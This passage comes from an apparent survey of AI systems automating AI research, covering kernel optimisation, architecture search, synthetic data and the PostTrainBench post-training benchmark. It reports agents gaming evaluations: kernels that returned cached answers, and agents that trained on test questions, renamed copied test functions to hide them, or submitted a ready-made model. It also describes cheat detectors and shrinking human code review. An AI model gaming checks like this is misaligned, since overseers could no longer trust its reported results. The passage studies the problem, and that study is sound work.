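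Google DeepMind's follow-up a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Google's engineers now use it regularly when designing new chips. In two days, it also found better rules for what to discard from a cache (a small, fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's, where the gain was 1 percent.

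Google's "days of automated experiments" also exclude the time it can take to define the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. The experts spent many months refining their goals and constraints until the system produced valid solutions, because some constraints only became apparent from its earlier results. A faster kernel is easier to define than a new piece of mathematics, but someone still has to decide what counts as correct.

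### From 3 times faster to 52

Anthropic uses the same kind of loop when it has each new Claude model speed up the code that trains a small model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, enough to cut an hour of training to roughly 70 seconds. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

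These multiples don't apply to Anthropic's real training runs. The company notes that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing the results with each other is more useful, since every model and the human researcher worked on the same task. But the human figure covers only eight hours of work, so it doesn't show what a person could achieve in a week.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight GPUs to train a small language model to a fixed error on held-out text as fast as they can. The first entries took 45 minutes. By early 2026, the record was 96.8 seconds, about 28 times faster, and the code had very little room left for improvement. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of that name then cut the record to 95.2 seconds, a gain of 1.6 percent, after eight rounds of changes. The system refined the kernels, improved how they loaded data from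 memory and removed some repeated calculations. Two earlier AI systems, Locus and Hiverge, had gained 0.9 and 1.3 percent. All three results are independent of Anthropic, though the Aster result comes from the paper that presents the system.

The gains of 52 times and 1.6 percent are compatible, because the first system started with poorly optimized code and the second with code that many competitors had already optimized. A large AI company's training code falls between the two. Google's gain of 1 percent suggests that it is closer to the speedrun code, at least where experts have already worked on it. Google's result dates from 2025, and the Aster paper appeared in February 2026, two months before the Mythos Preview result. Newer models may find larger gains in well-optimized code than these systems did.

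*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) offers a way to reduce the influence of the starting code. It contains 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and calculates the shortest time the chip could physically need for each one. It then scores a new kernel by how much it closes the gap between a fixed baseline and that limit. A kernel that takes 4 milliseconds is 2.5 times as fast as a 10-millisecond baseline and 25 times as fast as a 100-millisecond one. If the chip could do the job in 2 milliseconds, the kernel could still be twice as fast, whichever baseline is used.

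### Programs that game the score

The physical limit also helps to catch programs that score well without doing the work, a problem that Recursive's engineers met too. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that wrote kernels for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. In early runs, the reported speed-up sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because a kernel could return answers it had stored the first time it was executed. These answers were correct for the test, so the kernel passed, but it would have been useless in a real model, where the inputs keep changing.

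The researchers responded by adding rules against such tricks to every agent's first prompt. People also designed the evaluation and redirected the agents when progress stalled, but they did not review or edit the kernel code. This made the evaluation especially important, because no one was reading the code to catch tricks it missed.

A speed-up of 1,000 times is obviously suspicious, but smaller cheats are harder to detect. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) combines two checks. The first rejects any kernel that runs faster than the hardware could do the full calculation, since it must have skipped some of the work. This check would miss a kernel that skips a tenth of the work but still runs slower than that limit. For such cases, the second check uses a language model to look for missing steps, based on a structured description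 of the work the kernel should do.

*SOL-ExecBench* also holds the chip's clock speed constant during measurement. It clears a cache on the chip and runs each candidate program in a separate process, which makes it harder for a program to benefit from leftovers of an earlier run, and it scans the code for common tricks. These defences cover known ways to cheat, so a capable agent may still find a new one.

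### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

Agents can also pass tests without cheating but write code that a project's maintainers wouldn't accept. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues examined this in a March study (METR, 2026) using SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 problems from the SWE-bench test of real bug fixes. Four maintainers of three of its open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and decided whether they would merge each one.

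The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. Because reviewers differ and standards change, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, the model scored 50 percent.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem. The acceptance rate also seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this result weak because it depends on which models are compared.

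The agents in the study had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored the usual requirement for proper tests, which made the agents' code easier to accept. The human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not hold for larger changes.

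A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, which usually means that the problems were in the models' training data. Contamination can inflate test scores, but it doesn't explain the gap in METR's study, which is between test results and maintainers' judgments of the same changes. A more serious limit is that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and Anthropic's staff think Claude's code has improved since then.

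Tests don't reveal this failure. It appears when someone reads the change and asks for corrections, or much later, when an engineer tries to build on the code and can't follow it. A developer that relies on agents therefore needs people with enough time to read the code they write.

### More changes than people can read

The company that He and colleagues studied ran short of that time. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attributed a smaller increase, about 1.5 times, to the AI tools after comparing each developer's output before and after adopting them and allowing for changes that affected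 everyone in the same month.

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people who reviewed them grew by only half. Each reviewer then had about twice as many to handle, and the company passed much of the work to AI:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
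| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew substantially. If 11 percent of pull requests already had no human review in early 2025, the number without it grew about ninefold. People commented on more changes than before, but they couldn't keep up with the increase.

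A person approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. That share stayed level while the number of pull requests tripled. Some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

None of this appeared in the number of merged changes, which the company used to measure success, or in the usual signs of bad code. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The clearest sign of trouble was in the review records, which a company has to choose to examine.

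AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision. In these comparisons, reviewers were about as likely to look at AI-written changes as at others. Both kinds of change were getting less human review than before.

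*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. AI-written pull requests had a lower review rate, by a median of about 8 percentage points, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without signs of AI use.

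*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. Some of these may still have been read, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. Agents also wrote 72 percent of the review comments. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged changes that people made with AI help had no review or comment from anyone but their author. AI-assisted changes also closed faster than changes by people alone, the opposite of the delay at the company. Unlike the company result, though, the open-source figure is a plain average that doesn't adjust for author, month or size.

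No comparable review records are public for any frontier AI company. The company in He and colleagues' study builds AI features into its products but doesn't train frontier models, and its generous tool budget makes it an unusually favourable case. But Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck in its own work.

Hiring more reviewers would help but would offset part of the saving. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review depth as well as output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of code people no longer read. At an AI developer, that code can include the training program for the model that will write and review the next changes.

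## Designing architectures and learning methods

A training program implements researchers' decisions about how the network passes information and how it learns from its errors. Agents have had less independence in making those decisions than in writing the code. The ZGCM team gave architecture design and learning algorithm design the lowest agreed level among its 11 kinds of task.

### An attention layer, an optimiser and a preference loss

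An attention layer is the part of a Transformer that lets each position in a text use information from other positions. The standard version compares every position with every other, so 1,000 tokens require about a million comparisons and 10,000 tokens about 100 million. With linear attention, computation grows only in proportion to the text's length because, instead of going back over the text, the layer reads from a fixed-size memory that it updates after each token. The memory can't hold everything, so the designer has to decide what to keep, correct and discard. DeltaNet, which was designed by humans, uses the memory to predict the value that belongs with the current token, then stores a correction for the error.

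An optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual choice for language models has long been AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give its new value for a weight *w* as:

*w* − *η* · *m* / (√*v* + *ε*) − *η* · *λ* · *w*

Here *m* is a running average of the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and *v* is a running average of the slope's square. The learning rate *η* sets the step size, *λ* shrinks the weight slightly each time, and *ε* prevents division by zero. If the slope keeps the same sign, *m* is about as large as √*v* and the weight moves a full step. If the sign keeps changing, positive and negative slopes mostly cancel out in *m* and the weight barely moves. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts a whole grid of weights together instead of one weight at a time.

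Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. In one form of post-training, people mark the better of two answers to a prompt, and a preference loss turns that choice into a number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, uses the loss log(1 + e^(−*βρ*)), where *ρ* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other, and *β* is a fixed setting. The loss is 0.69 when *βρ* is 0, falls to 0.13 at 2 and rises to 2.13 at −2. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* that other functions of *ρ* can replace this one, and there is no agreement on which works best.

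### A score that comes late and can mislead

Testing a new architecture takes longer than testing a program repair, which an agent can check within minutes by running the tests. A new attention layer can run without errors and still be worse than the old one, and finding out requires training a model with it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that one broken constraint can silently corrupt the training. For example, if a layer accidentally gives each position access to the tokens that follow, its prediction error is misleadingly low because the model can see the tokens it is supposed to predict.

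Even a comparison between two correct designs can mislead. Wen and colleagues retested ten alternatives to the optimiser AdamW, several of which were claimed to train models up to twice as fast. Improving only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe also made training up to twice as fast, so an alternative could seem to double the speed only because its inventors had tuned it better than AdamW. The ranking of optimisers could also change late in training, so a researcher who stops early to save money may pick the wrong one. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters (weights), but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

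### Neural architecture search and its menu

Neural architecture search, the AutoML method of the 2010s, chose from a fixed set of parts, such as kinds of layer, and ways to connect them. A search rule picked a combination, a training run produced its score, and the rule used the scores so far to pick the next combination. Five kinds of part for each of twelve positions already gives about 244 million designs, so the rule had to find good ones by testing only a tiny fraction of them.

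The Evolved Transformer of 2019 came from automated search of this type. It combines attention with convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions. In 2023, an automated search for optimisers produced Lion, which needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two. Lion's developers claimed that it outperformed Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on a wide range of tasks. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it was at most 5 percent slower than AdamW and sometimes better, but it fell further behind as the models grew.

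### Language models that write the loss

A language model can propose any method it can write as code, rather than choosing from a fixed set of options. Sakana AI calls this approach LLM-squared because one language model helps improve the training of another. Lu and colleagues, from Sakana AI, Oxford and Cambridge, used GPT-4 to invent preference losses. They first gave it several known losses and their scores. GPT-4 then wrote a new loss in Python, and if the code passed a basic check, the system fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with it. The system gave GPT-4 the resulting score before its next attempt. The starting model, the data and all settings other than the loss stayed the same.

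The model trained with the best of about 100 losses scored 7.98 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test with GPT-4 as the judge, while a model trained with DPO scored 7.89. That 0.09 gain is hard to tell from noise, because a second model trained with DPO scored 7.81, 0.08 below the first. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that Lu and colleagues had kept out of the search, the model trained with the new loss beat GPT-4's answers 10.7 percent of the time, against 11.2 percent for DPO.

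The researchers focused most on a different loss, DiscoPOP, which had ranked sixth among the discovered losses on MT-Bench. Answers from a model trained with it beat GPT-4's 13.2 percent of the time. This figure and DPO's each have a standard error of about one percentage point, so DiscoPOP's lead over DPO is encouraging but far from certain. DiscoPOP blends DPO's formula with an exponential one, in proportions that depend on *ρ*. GPT-4 combined familiar parts in a new way, and the human researchers decided which of the resulting losses was worth keeping.

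### Agents that design whole layers

ASI-Arch, built by Xu, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes, writes the code for an entire attention layer. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop to redesign a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave the design work to a team of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

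| | ASI-Arch | ASI-Evolve | The 16-agent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI could change | The attention layer, as long as its cost grew more slowly than standard attention's | How training credits each answer and updates the weights | The memory of a linear attention layer, and how the layer updates and reads it |
| Candidates | 1,773 experiments | 300 rounds | 63 trained designs in 80 rounds |
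| Compute | About 20,000 GPU hours | 150 training steps per candidate, then 300 for the finalists | Per candidate, as much as an older design needs for 15 billion tokens |
| Model sizes | 20 million, 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters | 4 billion, then 14 billion | 150 million, then 1.3 billion |
| Baseline | DeltaNet | GRPO | Gated DeltaNet-2 |
| Best result at the largest size | 52.0 against 51.0, averaged over 14 tests | 31.7 against 20.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 54.5 against 52.7 on common-sense questions |

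In each round, ASI-Arch gives a language model one of its ten best designs to modify, four others for comparison, and a few relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 human-written papers. The model writes the rationale and the code together. Other models check that the idea is new and that the code is sound. The system then tests the design in a training run and adds an analysis of the result to the shared record. Each design's score combines prediction error, benchmark results and a language model's rating of the design. The system discards any design with a suspiciously low error, because its layers may be using future tokens.

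At 20 million parameters, 1,350 of the 1,773 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks, so testing at this size filtered out few of them. Xu, Liu and colleagues scaled about 150 of the designs that passed to 340 million parameters, and 105 of these beat the existing designs. They then scaled five of the 105 to 1.3 billion parameters. The five scored an average of 0.56 points above DeltaNet, with gains ranging from 0.07 to 0.97. The largest gain was nearly three times that of Mamba2, a strong human design. But Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same table, so a difference of half a point may not mean much.

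The five finalists also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware and needed 42 to 99 percent more memory. Xu, Liu and colleagues consider this the same practical range, but a company with a fixed number of chip hours could train DeltaNet on more text and might recover some of the difference. Xu, Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the system designs the mechanism but not the low-level kernels, so an efficient version may be hard to build. The architecture search in their paper is the same 1,773 rounds, with the same scores, that Xu, Liu and colleagues report, so it shouldn't count as a second success. The two papers disagree on whether the largest models trained on 15 billion or 100 billion tokens.

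ASI-Evolve also produced alternatives to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average for the same problem. One new algorithm instead compares each answer with each of the others. Ten of the new algorithms beat GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and three of those improved results in all the tested fields on a 14-billion-parameter model. One of the largest gains, from 20.0 to 31.7 percent on AIME 2024, amounts to only three or four more correct answers, because the contest has 30 problems. The paper lists five of the algorithms, and two of them tied with GRPO on that contest.

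The 16-agent project set stricter limits on computing. It gave every design the same amount, and none could make a training step more than 20 percent slower. Each agent had a profile from a different scientific field and kept private notes between rounds. A scheduling rule favoured agents whose recent ideas had helped, but also gave turns to those with few attempts.

Several agents worked in turn on the winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). One added a second, simpler memory that supplies the same context to every query. Another changed how the layer interprets that context, and an agent with a background in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections. A later version updated the main memory first, which improved text prediction but weakened retrieval. Another agent noticed the trade-off and reversed the order, which produced the winning version. Without the scientific profiles,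 the agents' best design scored about half as well on the project's combined measure, but each setup was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

In all three projects, people still chose the kind of component, the baseline and the score. People also set the task, the evaluator and the metric in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), another architecture-design system, in which an agent proposes new designs. A poor choice of score can misdirect the search. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only text prediction, the agents' best design predicted one set of texts much better but did worse on common-sense questions and retrieval.

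### What a larger model reveals

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained the Evolved Transformer and the ordinary Transformer at five sizes. The scores below are from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The times are estimates for pretraining only, based on the paper's reported training speeds on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Time to pretrain both |
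|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 7 hours |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 13 hours |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 32 hours |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 110 hours |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | about 290 hours |

A researcher who stopped after the two smallest sizes would have spent about 20 hours and chosen the Evolved Transformer. The next comparison takes another 32 hours, and the Evolved Transformer finishes 3.5 points behind. The two base models have almost the same number of parameters, but the small Evolved Transformer has about a third more than the other small model, which may explain part of its early lead. There was some warning in other scores, such as those on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, where the Evolved Transformer was behind at every size.

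The XL models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the compute needed for checking rises steeply with size. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens. By that rule, one 1.3-billion-parameter run in the 16-agent project used about as much compute as the entire search over 63 designs, and the comparison needed four such runs.

CFDN passed its check, though its strengths changed with scale. At 150 million parameters, it led its baseline by 4 points on synthetic retrieval tests and was slightly behind on common-sense questions. At 1.3 billion, it led by 0.4 points on retrieval and 1.9 points on common sense. The quick retrieval test that guided the search had shown a larger lead of 21 points.

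The best choice for a simple training setting can also change with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how often to repeat a limited supply of text. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 worked better for one with 80 million.

Small tests can also undervalue a good idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads a text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. A search on tiny models would have revealed only the start of the Transformer's advantage, and might have selected a design whose lead was larger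 at that size but shrank as models grew.

Human researchers have also drawn wrong conclusions from small-scale tests. An influential 2020 rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data gave too little weight to data, partly because its evidence came from small models. A 2022 study corrected it. People and AI systems both face this difficulty, and an agent that proposes ideas faster doesn't reduce the compute needed to test each one at large scale.

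### Many small steps or a few large ideas

How much these systems could contribute depends partly on how much progress comes from small improvements. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the yearly efficiency gain to small changes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supports that view with a statistical analysis of past models. It attributes about 20 percent of the gains from better algorithms over nine years to the Transformer, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and finds no clear slowdown after the Transformer was introduced. If most progress comes from small changes, a system that reliably finds modest improvements could take over much of the work without making a major breakthrough. The number of successful designs ASI-Arch found grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which suggests that it would have found more with more computing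 power.

Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They removed or replaced individual innovations and measured how much more computing a model needed. Most changes to the Transformer since 2017 each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Two larger changes, from the LSTM to the Transformer and from the 2020 budget rule to the 2022 one, account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct at the scale of 2023 models. They measure shares on a logarithmic scale, where two successive tenfold gains count equally. If they are right, a machine that finds only small improvements would miss most of the gains in efficiency.

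The 88 percent depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. They also reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times, well short of the earlier estimate of 22,000 that they set out to explain. But one of their direct measurements is a problem for the incremental view. The innovations they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient when combined, compared with the 21.7 times expected if the separate gains had multiplied. Many small discoveries may therefore improve efficiency much less in combination than their individually reported gains suggest.

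No AI system in these studies has produced anything comparable to the Transformer. Xu, Liu and colleagues had a language model trace the origins of ASI-Arch's ideas. It classed 10.1 percent as original across all designs, but only 6.6 percent in the best 105. It traced about half of the ideas to human papers and the other unoriginal ones to the system's own experiments. The best designs mostly recombined proven parts such as gates, which control how much information passes through. The researchers consider this sensible in a specialised field, and it probably is when the aim is to beat DeltaNet.

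It is weaker evidence that AI can't have a rare idea. All these searches started from an existing design and rewarded quick gains on small models, so an idea that needed a larger model or a different training method would have failed the first test. According to Gundlach and colleagues, people produced only two such ideas between 2012 and 2023, and ASI-Arch dates only from 2025.

None of these papers reports a released frontier model that uses an AI-designed attention layer, optimiser or preference loss. Recursive's own claim about Flint's architecture comes closest, while AlphaEvolve's faster kernel did not change Gemini's design. An AI-designed part could already be in use without having been made public, but even human inventions take time to reach large models. In 2025, Wen and colleagues found that newer optimisers were not yet widely used in real pretraining. Their notable exception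 was Kimi K2, a large Chinese model trained with a variant of Muon.

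## Producing the training data, the rewards and the post-training

Developers already train models on text, answers and grades that other models produced, though AI-designed attention layers may not have reached a released frontier model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and consider this kind of training the form of self-improvement closest to standard industrial practice.

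### How output becomes training material

Suppose a developer has too little text that explains organic chemistry step by step. The developer can give a model real textbook passages or a list of topics and ask for lessons, worked problems or dialogues. The prompts have to vary, because reusing one prompt tends to produce near copies. Software then removes duplicates and any passage that overlaps with test questions, and a second model grades the rest for accuracy and clarity. The developer trains the next model on a mix of human text and the synthetic text that passes these checks. People still choose the topics, write the grading instructions and read samples.

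Known answers allow stricter filtering of training data. In STaR, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program keeps those with the correct final answer, and the model trains on them before trying again. Some of these solutions may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so later methods also score the intermediate steps.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student trains on the answers. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can give the student more information. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.06. The finished text contains only "Canberra", but the probabilities also show that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer. Training on the probabilities reduces the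 sum of *p* · log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. The sum is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

In distillation, the student picks up the teacher's errors along with its skills, and sometimes traits that no reader could find in the text. Distillation also can't help the strongest model, which has no better teacher to copy. A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, gets around this by using the same model as both teacher and student, but putting the reference solution in the teacher's prompt. The student attempts the problem without the solution, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Chen and colleagues found no work on this method before 2026 and dozens of papers since. One known problem is that a model given the solution writes shorter, more direct text, so the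 student may learn to be brief instead of learning to solve the problem.

With AI feedback, a model ranks answers in place of people. The model in training writes two answers to a prompt, and a judge model picks one based on written criteria. A preference loss such as DPO can use that choice exactly as it would use a person's. Alternatively, a separate reward model learns to predict the judge's choices and then scores new answers.

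Early work on model judges, summarised by Chen and colleagues, found that the judges agreed with people about 80 percent of the time but favoured long answers, their own answers and answers in a particular position. Asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed, deals with the position bias, but the other two are harder to remove. Training can make them worse, because it pushes the model towards whatever the judge rewards. If training continues long enough, the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls while the judge's score keeps rising.

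### Practice tasks that come with a check

Reinforcement learning can avoid relying on a judge's preferences when a program can check the result. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, and the program gives 1 to each correct final answer and 0 to the others. If 4 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each score, so before any rescaling it pushes the model towards each correct attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

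For an agent, a practice problem is a small environment with a starting state (a broken codebase, for example), tools, an instruction and a verifier that inspects the final state. An agent can build one by writing the task and the verifier and preparing the files. Trial runs then show whether the task is solvable and hard enough to be useful. R-Zero, one of the systems in the survey, automates the choice of difficulty. It starts with a single model and no human-written tasks, and trains one copy to pose problems at the limit of what another copy can solve.

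*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces tasks in which an agent has to post-train a model, then collects records of the agents' work as training data. The aim is to build the skill of post-training into the next agent's weights instead of its scaffold.

These environments are only as good as their verifiers. *Veritas* (2026) introduces a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, and a loop for improving that system. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed one edit to the system. The loop rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark, and kept others only if they made the verifiers agree better with official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. It kept four of the 32 edits. Because the loop needed official verdicts, it couldn't have started in a field where nobody had settled what counts as a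 correct result.

Scale Labs, which publishes the research of the data company Scale AI, believes the hard part of expanding this kind of training is building environments that are realistic, accurate and scalable at the same time. It released its own framework for building them in October 2026.

### Ten hours to post-train a model

An agent that can generate data and run training code might be able to do all of post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving each agent a pretrained model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and one test on which to improve it. The agent has internet access, a script that scores models on the test, and one H100 GPU for ten hours. It receives no training data, starter code or suggested method, and it can't ask a person for help. It may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring script or start from a different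 model. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of four pretrained models and seven tests.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. Gemma initially solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public set of coding exercises, wrote a filter to exclude those containing any of more than 70 function names from the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, with 38 percent done. The agent then cut the set to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7 percent of the problems. A final training run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 percent. The agent's work took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to $30 for the GPU.

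The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. Each test's weight is proportional to 1/(*d* − *b*), where *b* is the pretrained models' score and *d* is the score of the developers' own post-trained versions. Closing a given share of that gap therefore adds the same amount to the overall score on every test. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March 2026 paper, averaged over the four models.

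| Test | Pretrained | Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' own versions | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical dialogue) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
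| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |

The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best agent score of 27.9, while the developers' versions still score 51.1. If the pretrained score also stayed the same, the best agent now closes about 47 percent of the gap between the pretrained models and the developers' versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9, so progress has been fast.

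The scores still somewhat overstate what the agents achieved. Pretrained models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and adding a few examples to the prompt raises their average from 7.5 to 18.1 without any further training. Most of Opus 4.6's remaining lead comes from function calling. On the other six tests, its models average 18.9, slightly below the 19.4 of pretrained models given examples. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, closing 61 percent of the gap only brings the models to about 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing.

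Agents beat the developers in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a function-calling test, where Google's version scored 67 percent. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91 percent, where Hugging Face's version scored 84 percent. In the third case, the agent's model scored 33 percent on GPQA and the developer's scored 31 percent, a difference of about nine answers out of 448. Rank and colleagues point out that the developers needed a model for many purposes, while the agent only had to prepare it for one test.

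The agents had complete freedom, but all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning and put their effort into the data and settings. Only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3 percent of its tasks. Many agents stopped well before the ten hours were up. Scores also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 with an open-source one, which was barely above the score with no training. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, several newer systems have improved results by organising the work more tightly. One of them, ANDES, generates new data in response to reports on what the model still gets wrong.

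Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30 points fairly easily, since that mainly requires teaching a model to follow instructions and use the right format. They think catching up with the developers will probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

### Agents that trained on the test

To catch cheating, a separate AI agent reads the code from each run, and any run it flags receives the pretrained model's score. In one round of checks, this agent raised 23 flags against five agents. Opus 4.6 had the most, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case, Opus copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, but left the logic and test cases unchanged. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times. After its own training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted the finished version of Qwen3-1.7B, although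 it was supposed to produce the model itself.

Some violations were less clearly deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it wasn't allowed to generate data through OpenAI's API, but it did so anyway more than four hours and several failed attempts later. Rank and colleagues think the model could probably no longer see the rule in its text by then. The same agent also trained on the function-calling test for three of the four pretrained models, apparently because the site that hosts the questions labels them "train". That makes its 89 percent on the same test less convincing. The judge presumably cleared that run, but the researchers acknowledge that it can miss violations.

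They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their counts don't establish this. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with 21.6 points and was never flagged for cheating, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 cheated on several tests and scored only 10.3 and 9.5.

### Strong and weak verifiers

In the *PostTrainBench* results, function calling, which a program can check, and creative writing, which needs a judge, are at opposite ends of the table. Chen and colleagues see a similar pattern across the research they surveyed. They rank verifiers by reliability and claim that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the verifier is more reliable.

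| Rank | Verifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
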